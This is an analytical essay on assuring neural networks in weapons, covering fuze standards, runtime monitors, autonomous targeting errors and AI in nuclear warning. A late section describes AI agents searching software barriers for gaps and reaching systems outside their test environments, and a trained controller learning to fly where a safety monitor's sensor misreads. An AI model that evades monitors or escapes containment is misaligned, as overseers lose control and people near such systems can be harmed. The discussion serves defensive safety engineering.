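For barriers, what matters is whether they fail at the same time, even if they give different wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on questions about Colombian law, and at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them. All fifteen therefore failed together on about one question in 62. Even if each model had been wrong half the time, fifteen independent models would all have failed together on only about one question in 33,000. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the shared failures, but hardly a difference this large. A majority vote of the fifteen was right on 84.3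 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

Choosing dissimilar models reduces shared mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns that two models' texts had in common. They then scored how often each pair made the same mistakes on ten sets of test questions, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for the maximum. The average score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086, roughly half that, for the most different.

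In the common-cause formula, the risk is twice the permitted level if only 0.1 per cent of failures are shared. These scores don't measure that fraction, and they come from exam questions rather than accidents, but none of them comes close to showing that much independence between networks. Two copies of the same network are worse, because they share every flaw. Lohn points out that human operators differ from one another, which gives some protection against a whole fleet failing in the same way.

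A network and a steel switch are much more likely to fail for different reasons than two networks are. Engineers could argue for that kind of independence with Brewer's method, by naming the mechanism each part relies on and asking what might defeat both.

### Guarantees without understanding

Some researchers think safety assurance can eventually rely far more on proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed building AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the chance that it doesn't.

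The control-system problems in the first row of the table are a small working example. The inputs are two to six numbers, such as a position and a speed, and the verifier has to show that the system stays within safe limits when it starts from any state in a bounded range that its certificate marks as safe. The best tools settled all twelve cases, finding a flaw in six and proving that the other six had none. The safety claim for a strong link is similar, since it covers every sequence of events that might reach the device.

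A related set of 80 problems concerns the stability of a small drone controlled by a network. The winning tool proved 68 of them and found violations in the rest. To make the calculation manageable, its designers replaced the drone's flight equations with another small neural network that approximates them. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and someone still has to show that the real drone behaves closely enough like it.

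For a weapon in an accident, that last step is the main obstacle, because a guarantee of this kind would need a mathematical model of crashes, fires and lightning in any combination. ENDS was designed to work without such a model. Specifying the required behavior is also hard. The classic tests for ACAS Xu check ten particular properties, which together fall well short of guaranteeing that the aircraft will not collide. Engineers often train a network because they cannot write down the rule they want. In the invented example, if they could define "accident" exactly in terms of sensor readings, a simple device could detect it and they would hardly need the network.

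Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International draw a stricter conclusion in *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024). In industries such as aviation, engineers must understand the behaviour of a critical component almost completely, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned components. They therefore recommend trusting learned components as little as possible and relying on simpler parts that engineers can assure in the ordinary way. They admit that this is difficult when the simpler parts also need a network to perceive their surroundings, as in a self-driving car.

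Their demand for understanding is part of a broader view of what an assurance argument should do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, called for each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion follows if the evidence is sound. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns that software can now generate assurance documents that look coherent although nobody has understood the risks. He wants the people who accept a risk to explain their understanding in a form that others can challenge, much as Stevens wanted designers to defend the hardware on the table.

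Nuclear safety has tried harder than any other field not to depend on human operators, which is why ENDS prefers passive parts. It is therefore a weak objection that the standard is too high because other industries rely on operators whom nobody fully understands. The verification results support a better objection. Engineers cannot say what each weight in a collision-avoidance network does, yet they know with near certainty that the network obeys some rules over a large range of encounters. For those rules, a proof provides the assurance that understanding was supposed to provide. Bloomfield and Rushby are right about large networks and about any task that nobody can specify, but they seem too pessimistic about a small network with a few measurable inputs and a clear requirement.

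### Property by property

| What the argument needs | Small network, few bounded inputs | Large network for images or language |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in a known direction | A proof can rule out the dangerous output within the stated region | Training makes the dangerous output rarer, but not impossible |
| Behaviour that follows from physics | None, but proof can take its place | None, and proof reaches only small changes to single inputs |
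| Few critical features to inspect | Proof makes this less necessary | Researchers can find some important features but cannot show that nothing else matters |
| Predictable response outside specified conditions | None, because the proof stops at the edge of the region | None, and errors increase as inputs become less familiar |
| Independence from other barriers | Engineers can argue for it against a mechanical barrier, but not assume it against another network | The same, and measurements show many shared errors between networks |

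The fourth row differs between Walske's two limits, one for normal environments and one for abnormal ones. The stockpile-to-target sequence describes the conditions a weapon is expected to encounter in normal environments, so engineers could in principle define them as a region and prove that a small network never gives the dangerous output inside it. That would support part of the one-in-a-billion claim, as long as the electronics worked and the sensors were accurate. The proof doesn't apply in an abnormal environment, because nobody can define the region and the hardware may not survive to run the network. A learned component therefore can't be justified as one of the two barriers that must hold in an accident.

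## Putting proven barriers around a learned component

A weapon can include a learned component if its safety argument does not depend on that component. Engineers assume that the network may send any signal at any moment, as a charred circuit board might. They put simple barriers between the network and the explosive, and base the safety argument on those barriers alone. Network errors may then make the weapon miss or fail, but cannot set it off while the barriers hold. Designers of conventional weapons already treat ordinary software this way.

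### Fuzes and the 100 per cent rule

The fuze of a conventional munition controls when the main charge goes off, and its safety and arming device keeps the charge from firing until the munition is well away from the people who launched it. The Army fuze engineer Redington (2024) writes in *Proving Fuze Safety* that fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism and tended to go off by accident. In the Second World War, designers began to require two independent signs of a real launch.

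The American standard for fuze safety is MIL-STD-1316. The current edition, F, dates from August 2017, and the US military confirmed it in *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023). It limits the chance of an accident at each stage of a launch, and Redington gives the figures:

| Stage | Chance that the fuze arms | Chance that the munition explodes |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
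| After launch, inside the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Outside the tube, before a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

To show that a design meets these limits, analysts draw a fault tree. Under guidance from the Army's fuze safety board, they enter software and microprocessors with a failure probability of around 100 per cent. Suppose a munition can explode before launch only if the software sends a false firing signal and a mechanical barrier also fails. If the barrier fails one time in a million, the chance of an explosion is

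*1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶.*

Analysts can delete the software's branch of the fault tree only if the barrier meets the safety limit by itself, because then nothing inside the software affects the result. Redington calls this pruning and recommends it for software-controlled triggers.

Analysts usually add the probabilities of alternative failures, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small but not when they are large. Two software faults at 100 per cent each would add up to 200 per cent, while the exact formula, *A + B − AB*, gives 100 per cent.

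A trained network could replace the software in this calculation without changing any of the numbers, because the analysts have already assumed the worst.

Showing that the barrier's failure rate is no more than one in a million is as hard for fuzes as for nuclear weapons. Under the previous edition, *MIL-STD-1316E*, developers had to verify the failure rate only "to the extent practical by test and analysis". By the zero-failure formula, a direct demonstration would use up three million fuzes. Designers at the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division have given this difficulty as one reason for their very conservative approach. Redington also warns against relying on inspection, and mentions certified components that failed because somebody had marked them "pass".

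The barrier also has to be in the right place. In the U.S. Air Force, the safety board for non-nuclear munitions has sole authority to assign hazard probabilities to each item, regardless of protections elsewhere in the system. A developer therefore can't use careful software on the aircraft to make up for a weak fuze.

### Isolating the barrier from the network

The 100 per cent rule fails if the software can also weaken the barrier. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes how edition F, then a draft, would deal with this. Designers would have to isolate the control of the safety features from every other process in the munition. Where they couldn't, they would have to explain why to the reviewers, and any part that helps to release a safety feature, including software, would count as part of the fuze and have to meet the standard itself.

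Under this rule, a learned network running on a guidance computer becomes part of the fuze if the computer signals to the fuze that a launch has taken place, but not if the fuze has its own launch sensor.

A fuze must have at least two independent safety features, and it may arm only after it senses conditions that occur during or after launch. Some fuzes have no mechanical block between the detonator and the main charge and rely instead on interrupting the electrical energy. In these fuzes, at least two safety features must control at least three breaks in the energy path. At least one break must be dynamic, meaning it must keep switching for energy to pass, so a switch stuck in either position stops the energy.

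Many of these safety features now use programmable chips. The Department of Defense's *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (2012), also known as JOTP-051, sets out how. Its requirements are the same as those of the 2011 version, which Hughes (2011), in *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices*, summarised for the fuze industry:

- Designers must use the least complex device that can practically do the job.
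- Nobody may be able to reprogram the device, and no credible environment may alter it.
- If every safety feature uses logic, at least two must use dissimilar kinds of device, with the logic for each physically separate.
- Developers must disclose, document and assess everything the device can do, including functions that the fuze never uses.
- Every device in production must have an identical configuration.
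- Power should reach the safety logic as late in the launch as practical, since an electronic fuze without power is safe.

Engineers could freeze a network's weights and copy them exactly, which would satisfy the rules on reprogramming and identical configuration. But the rules would still keep a large network out of a safety feature, because engineers could not assess everything it can do.

The rule on dissimilar devices addresses common-cause failures. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is a software fault present in every copy. The established defence there is also to use different designs.

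### Standards and machine learning

In *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems*, Ostar-Exel and Picinic (2026) reported in August 2026 that the fuze standards were being revised, with work started on edition G of MIL-STD-1316 and a revision of JOTP-051 in progress. They listed artificial intelligence among the technologies affecting the standards, along with hypersonic weapons, complex logic devices and unmanned munitions, and described new guidance on remotely controlled fuzes for armed drones. A July 2025 Pentagon order gives the weapons boards 30 days to respond to requests to arm small drones. In that time a board can probably check that a drone carries a proven fuze, but it could hardly assess a new neural network.

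Under the 2012 edition of MIL-STD-882, the Defense Department's general standard for system safety, developers classify each software function by how much control it has and how severe the consequences of a failure would be. The classification determines how thoroughly they must analyse and test it. That edition has no guidance on machine learning, and the department has been working on a revision. The 2012 approach transfers poorly to neural networks, because analysing a network's code reveals little about how its weights will make it behave.

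The Air Force sets separate criteria for software in nuclear weapon systems in its manual 91-119. The most critical software goes through a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis, in which a team independent of the developer looks for anything that could contribute to an accidental or unauthorised launch. This approach is older than modern neural networks and depends on reviewers being able to follow what the code does.

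According to Grosvenor and colleagues, June 2026 presidential guidance on national security requires fielded AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" under rigorous testing. Like the "positive measures" in the nuclear standards, these terms have no numerical threshold, so a designer can't tell from them how good a barrier has to be.

### A monitor, a switching rule and a fallback

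A fuze can stay locked until launch because nobody needs it before then. An aircraft or a robot has to keep acting, so its barrier has to let the controller work and override it only when necessary. This approach is called runtime assurance. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's.

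With a learned controller, the architecture works as follows:

1. The network proposes an action, such as a change of speed.
2. A monitor measures the state of the machine and calculates whether a simple, verified fallback could still keep it safe if the network stayed in control until the next check.
3. If the answer is no, a switching rule gives control to the fallback.
4. When the machine is well inside the safe region again, the rule may return control to the network.

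A robot driving towards a wall makes a simple example, with invented numbers. The fallback is to brake. The robot moves at speed *v*, the monitor checks it every *t* seconds, the motor can accelerate it at *a*, and the brakes slow it at *b*. The monitor has to switch if the distance to the wall is less than

*vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b.*

The terms *vt + ½at²* are the distance the robot could cover before the next check, and the rest is the distance it needs to stop. Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres per second, the monitor checks it every half second, and both *a* and *b* are 1 metre per second squared. If engineers could rely on the network to hold its speed, they could leave *a* out, and the monitor could wait until the wall was 3 metres away. Since they make no claim about the network, they have to assume that it may accelerate at full power. The monitor must then act at 4.25 metres,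 which leaves the robot with 1.25 metres less space to use.

The result holds for any network, however badly trained, but it depends on the brakes. If a wet floor halves their effect, a robot that has accelerated in this way will hit the wall at about 1.8 metres per second, even though the monitor worked as designed.

The best-known working example is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter, in service since 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a digital map of the terrain, and calculates when the pilot would run out of room to recover. If the pilot hasn't reacted by then, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then gives back control. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had blacked out in a hard turn. By 2019 its developers credited it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft. The system has no model of the pilot's judgement,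 so it would work much the same way if a neural network were flying.

Test crews have since flown an aircraft under learned control, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can hand its controls to experimental software. According to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the X-62A made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023 while engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In the first dogfight against a crewed F-16, safety pilots were on board to take over but did not need to. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed a rescue, the record would support only the claim that fewer than about 13 per cent of such flights need one. The protection around the software made it acceptable to fly it on so little evidence and to keep changing it.

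Grosvenor and colleagues, who work for a company that sells such systems, find that guidance in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power increasingly follows this pattern. They acknowledge that their sources range from research papers to a proposed rule and don't form a single certification regime.

### Two robots on nuclear sites

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) presents a safety case for an imaginary robot boat that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel and uses a learned image classifier to navigate. Anderson and Dennis consider it infeasible for now to place any safety claim on the classifier, so the claim rests on whiskers around the hull. When a whisker touches something, it trips a small switch that cuts the power to the propellers. This guard is crude, since a cleverer robot might have steered round the obstacle, but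 engineers can analyse it completely.

Anderson and Dennis's alternative design adds a conventional collision sensor, such as an ultrasonic one. Either the sensor or the classifier can trigger evasive action, so the classifier can cause an unnecessary manoeuvre but cannot cancel a necessary one. A separate controller then steers the boat using explicit rules that engineers can check mathematically. Anderson and Dennis judge the tools for this design not yet mature enough to use.

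*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary wheeled robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. A supervising program compares each reading with two thresholds. The robot slows down if the reading is above the lower threshold, and stops and waits for someone to retrieve it if the reading is above the higher one. In both states it ignores commands from its operator or navigation system.

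### A munition with a learned target recogniser

A hypothetical munition that soldiers fire from a tube has a camera and a network that recognises military vehicles. When the network classifies something as a target, the guidance computer steers towards it and sends the firing signal. A separate fuze arms only after its own sensors have detected launch and flight, and an arming delay has passed.

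| Stage | Possible error by the network | What prevents an explosion | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and transport | A fault powers it up and it reports a target | The fuze has sensed no launch | Yes |
| Inside the tube | It mistakes the tube wall for a target | The arming delay has not passed | Yes, with a stricter fuze or another block |
| Early flight | It reports the launch crew's own truck | The arming delay has not passed | Yes, to about 1 in 1,000 |
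| Flight after arming | It steers outside the permitted area | A monitor compares position with a boundary | Yes, if the position is reliable |
| Target selection | It mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one | Nothing in the fuze | No |

The limits for the tube show how strict the 100 per cent rule can be. The standard allows a fuze to arm there at most one time in 10,000, and the munition to explode at most one time in a million. If the network always sends a firing signal, the munition will explode every time the fuze arms early, and the chance of an explosion could be 100 times the limit. The designer must make early arming 100 times rarer than the standard requires, or add a barrier that keeps the firing signal from the fuze until the munition has left the tube. A simple switch could do that without relying on any claim about the network.

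The arming delay must last until the munition reaches a safe distance. *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a set of training slides, illustrates this with cars. If the safe distance is five car lengths, a delay of 5.1 is enough but three is not. During this stage the standard allows one fuze in 1,000 to arm too soon, so if the network always fires, 10,000 launches could cause ten explosions too close to the crew. To claim a lower risk because the network usually behaves well, engineers would have to show how often it reports a false target in early flight, and the barriers were meant to avoid relying on that sort of claim.

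Once the munition is armed and clear, the fuze will act on the network's signal. A simple monitor can still enforce a geographical boundary or a time limit, because the munition can measure its position and the time. The monitor can't check whether the vehicle in the picture is a legitimate target, because only the network can make that distinction.

### When a monitor has nothing to check

Runtime assurance therefore needs an unsafe condition that a simple device can measure, such as height above the ground or radiation dose, and a fallback that is safe whenever the monitor might trigger it. Stopping is safe for the wheeled robot in the radiation store if somebody can retrieve it. For the fuel pond, Anderson and Dennis list a robot that nobody can retrieve as a hazard in itself. A munition that aborts in flight still lands and may leave unexploded ordnance, which the Army reviews separately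 from the fuze.

The network can also wear a barrier out by triggering it too often. Anderson and Dennis accept that their design needs at least a minimal claim about how often the robot will run into things. A guard that acts too often deteriorates, and operators may ignore or disable it. Suppose a guard fails once in 1,000 uses. If the network steers the boat at the wall ten times a year, the guard will let through one collision in 100 years. If it does so ten times a day, there will be a collision roughly every three months. A fuze avoids this problem because it ignores all false signals until it arms, so it doesn't have to react to each one.

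### Accidents do not search for a way through

All the nuclear barriers, and most of the arithmetic behind them, assume that nothing is trying to get past them. Donnell defines incompatibility as the use of energy or information "that will not be duplicated inadvertently". Spray and Cooper's figure of one in eight million for the unique signal therefore doesn't apply to anyone who has a copy of the pattern.

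A capable AI agent, meaning a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal, resembles such a person more than it resembles a fire. Suppose a software barrier can receive a billion different messages and wrongly lets one of them through. An accident that sends 1,000 random messages has a one in a million chance of hitting the gap. An agent that can read the program, try a message and learn from the reply may find it in an afternoon. Engineers therefore need to show that no gap exists, whereas for accidents it is enough that gaps are rare.

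Multiplying the barriers' failure rates also stops working. Two barriers of this kind might each fail in one accident in a million, and if their failures were independent, both would fail in one accident in a trillion. But an agent that gets past one barrier can use what it learned against the other, so the failures may not be independent. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that AI agents under test had reached computer systems outside their test environments.

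The target recogniser in the munition only scores each image and can't try alternatives, so it is not an agent of this kind. But training is itself a search, and it can find gaps in the barriers. If engineers train a flight controller in simulation and penalise it whenever the monitor steps in, they reward any behaviour that avoids intervention. This includes flying safely, but also flying where the monitor's sensor gives wrong readings. To avoid this, engineers can leave the monitor out of training and equip it with sensors that the network can't influence.

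The mechanical barriers hold up better than software because there are so few ways to try to get past them. A recogniser connected to a fuze by one wire can only switch the signal on or off, and neither state moves a mechanism that responds to acceleration. An agent with access to the maintenance computers, the design files or the people who send commands has many more ways to try. Engineers can reduce that access by removing connections, but they can't calculate a failure rate for the access that remains, just as Stevens couldn't for unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

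## When the dangerous act is the network's own judgement

Once its fuze has armed, a munition is supposed to explode, and the network's output determines where. If the network labels a school bus as a tank, every barrier in the weapon opens just as it would for a real tank.

### Unauthorised function and wrong judgement

An unauthorised function is something a weapon does without a deliberate order, such as detonating in a fire. A wrong judgement is a mistake in carrying out an order, such as attacking the wrong vehicle. The nuclear criteria cover only unauthorised functions, so a barrier can enforce them by staying closed until a deliberate signal arrives. A strong link can do this without any information about where the warhead is going.

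On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. In both cases a Patriot crew had deliberately put the system into action, so a barrier against premature firing would not have saved either aircraft.

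To stop only the wrong shots, a barrier would need a signal that accompanies right engagements and is missing from wrong ones. Military aircraft carry transponders to help tell friend from enemy, but a silent transponder can mean an enemy or a fault, and the Tornado's was probably faulty. Civilian trucks carry no equivalent. Without such a signal, right and wrong engagements differ only in what the target is, which engineers are using the network to determine.

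Aviation engineers already hold missile launch to a stricter standard than targeting. Lohn lists launch among the functions that need one of the two strictest levels of software assurance, which correspond roughly to one failure per ten million to one billion hours. Weapons targeting belongs to lower levels, at roughly one failure per 1,000 to 100,000 hours. On these figures, engineers accept a failure rate for targeting at least a hundred times higher than for launch.

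### When staying inert is not safe

A stored warhead that has become a dud harms nobody, so the designers of ENDS could let an accident ruin the weapon. A ship's defence against incoming missiles has no such safe state. Suppose three barriers stand between the sensor and the gun, and each independently blocks one justified shot in 100. If 20 missiles attack and each needs one shot, the barriers have about a 45 per cent chance of blocking at least one of those shots.

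Designers of such a system have to balance two errors. If the gun fires only when the network's score is very high, it will let some missiles through. If it fires at lower scores, it will shoot at more friendly aircraft. Improving the network reduces both errors, but no threshold eliminates either.

In a memo on drone defence signed on 28 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. The House panel of 1990 wanted the opposite burden for nuclear weapons, where officials would have to show that a weapon was safe. The memo leaves the rules on using counter-drone weapons unchanged. Hegseth issued a corrected version in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected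 copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

### Limits on area, time, targets and number

The number of wrong engagements depends on how many harmless objects the network has to judge. If it mistakes one harmless object in 1,000 for a target, it will make 10 mistakes on average over 10,000 harmless objects.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in its 2005 report on the Patriot that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties over Iraq among some 60 Patriot units. The units therefore had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. At one error per million opportunities, the same as the nuclear limit for accidents, a few mistakes would still have been likely.

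Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that commanders control this number. Rules about the munition's position, the time and the number of shots fired are as checkable as a fuze's arming delay.

**Area.** Suppose a boundary reduces the number of harmless objects from 10,000 to 100. The same network's expected number of mistakes then falls from 10 to 0.1. If the area also contains ten real targets and the network finds nine of them, more than half of its engagements would be wrong without the boundary, and about one in 90 with it.

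A short time limit greatly reduces the expected number of mistakes, because the area the targets may have reached grows with the square of the delay. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If they can drive at 30 kilometres an hour, they may be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. With one civilian vehicle per square kilometre and an error rate of one in a thousand, the network would have to judge about 314 civilian vehicles and would make 0.3 mistakes on average. If the swarm arrived after two minutes, the area would be about 3 square kilometres and the expected number of mistakes about 0.003.

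**Type of target.** The Israeli Harpy drone, in use since the early 1990s, attacks radar transmitters, which a simple receiver can detect. Restricting a weapon to radars excludes most civilian objects, but it doesn't show that a particular radar is a legitimate target, and an enemy can set up a decoy. Simple rules can also be wrong. The human-written flight-path rules that the Patriot used to classify the Tornado were too broad.

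A cap on the number of engagements limits the worst case. In the example without a boundary, the network would attack nine real targets and ten harmless objects. If it had to stop after three attacks, about 1.6 would be wrong on average, instead of 10. The cap does not make the first attack more likely to be right. A cap matters most when many munitions carry the same network, because they share its mistakes.

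These limits can reduce the expected harm by a factor of 100 or more, and a monitor can enforce them without understanding the network. But reaching one wrong engagement in a million missions with this network would require an average of only 0.001 harmless objects per mission, so the area would have to be empty of them in about 999 missions out of 1,000. Commanders might manage that over open sea, but are unlikely to in a town. Where they do, the safety claim rests on the area being empty, which people can check, and the network's accuracy hardly matters. Elsewhere, some of the risk still depends on the network's judgement.

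### A person as the last barrier

A human reviewer could approve each target before the weapon attacks. If the reviewer independently catches 99 per cent of the network's mistakes, the 10 expected errors fall to 0.1. If the reviewer accepts half of the network's answers without checking them, about 5 remain.

| Arrangement | Harmless objects in the area | Expected wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|
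| Network alone | 10,000 | 10 |
| Network with a cap of three attacks | 10,000 | About 1.6 |
| Reviewer who catches 99 per cent of mistakes | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Reviewer who defers half the time | 10,000 | About 5 |
| Boundary, no reviewer | 100 | 0.1 |
| Boundary, and a reviewer who defers half the time | 100 | About 0.05 |

The reviewer's figure of 99 per cent also depends on the reviewer's errors being independent of the network's. If both rely on the same blurred image, the blur can mislead both. If one in ten of the network's mistakes comes from an image that would fool anyone, the reviewer will miss those too, and the expected number of wrong engagements rises from 0.1 to about 1.1.

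Experiments suggest that people often rely on automated aids even when the aids fail. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and some without. When the computer failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

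Experts do better, but not by enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 per cent for the least experienced. If those figures carried over to targeting, experienced reviewers would leave between 5 and 6 of the 10 errors in the example and inexperienced ones about 8. The figures may be too pessimistic, because rating a mammogram on a scale is harder than rejecting a target that is obviously a bus. They may also be too optimistic, because the radiologists were not working under fire with a minute to decide.

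The pattern is more complicated in military tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of a human or an AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI slightly distrusted it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training may therefore help, but a short course could leave operators more deferential to AI than no training at all.

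A more accurate network can also make its reviewer worse at catching errors. Suppose the network's error rate falls tenfold, to one expected error in 10,000 objects. If the reviewer, having seen almost no mistakes, now catches only 80 per cent of them, an expected 0.2 errors remain, twice as many as with the worse network and the alert reviewer.

Human approval is also easier to remove than a strong link. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate autonomously and need an operator's approval only because of policy. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although in 2023 its operator still made the final decision to attack. Changing doctrine or a software setting could remove the approval step without any change to the hardware.

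### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

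The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. According to Just Security, the phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately flexible. In the example of the scattered tank formation, it is unclear whether the operator's selection of the formation still covers a single tank that the swarm finds hiding 20 minutes later.

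The limits on area and time are firmer. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for input. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack are exempt if they fire only at objects, not people, and an operator can intervene. This exemption fits the argument about inertness, since these are the weapons for which waiting does the most harm.

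The directive sets no numerical limit on wrong engagements and no minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, though it requires the department's research chief to oversee the setting of those thresholds. It also states that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. Unlike Walske's criteria, which fix the acceptable level in advance for every weapon, the directive leaves it to the people who review each one.

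In December 2024 the Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual, number 5000.101, on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testing can achieve more here than for nuclear safety because the errors are much more common. Judging about 3,000 harmless objects without a mistake would support a claim of at most one error in 1,000, and a test of that size is practical. But the test objects have to resemble those on the battlefield, and an enemy will try to ensure that they don't. The directive asks for tests against adaptive adversaries, which are much harder to stage. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the test office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its former size.

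The rules may already have changed, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. At the end of September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply autonomous systems to the whole military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

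Weapon programmes may not follow such guidance closely. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and four said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The Pentagon division that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

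### AI in nuclear decisions

A wrong judgement that an enemy has attacked could defeat every nuclear safeguard. If a faulty warning led a president to order a launch, crews would send the correct signals and the strong links would let the weapons arm, as designed.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Petrov was an effective barrier because he had a reason for doubt that did not come from the satellites.

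Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that operators of automated warning systems may surrender their judgement to the machine in a crisis. They also note that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer and could give leaders more time to decide. They expect countries that fear losing their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to accept the risks. These countries would also have the least time to check a warning.

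The United States has held that people should stay in control, but the legal basis for that position is weaker than it was. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In October 2024, a framework attached to the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 prohibited agencies from using AI to remove that human. The following month, Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That December, Congress adopted a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

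The June 2026 memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance", which on a plain reading includes the prohibition in the framework. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex, which may or may not restore the prohibition. The statement by Congress still stands, but it covers how people carry out the decision, not the warnings and analysis that inform it, and it is not a prohibition with penalties. The warnings and analysis, where a network's judgement could do the most damage, therefore have the least public protection.

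### What aviation and nuclear regulators accept

Civil regulators have mostly confined learned components to roles where a person or a conventional system makes the final decision. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI applications into three levels: assistance to people, teamwork between people and machines, and advanced automation. Its 2024 guidance covers only the first two levels, and only networks that stop learning before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap recommends starting with lower-risk uses, and also separates networks with fixed weights from those that keep learning in service.

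According to Lohn, the car industry's safety standard grades each hazard by its severity, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver can control it. If the driver can hardly intervene, a life-threatening failure in common situations falls under the strictest level, which corresponds to about one failure in 100 million hours. If the driver can easily take over, the requirement loosens to about one in ten million. Restricting the car to conditions in which the danger almost never arises loosens it further, to about one in a million. As cars drive themselves more, drivers pay less attention, and engineers can no longer count on human control to justify a looser requirement.

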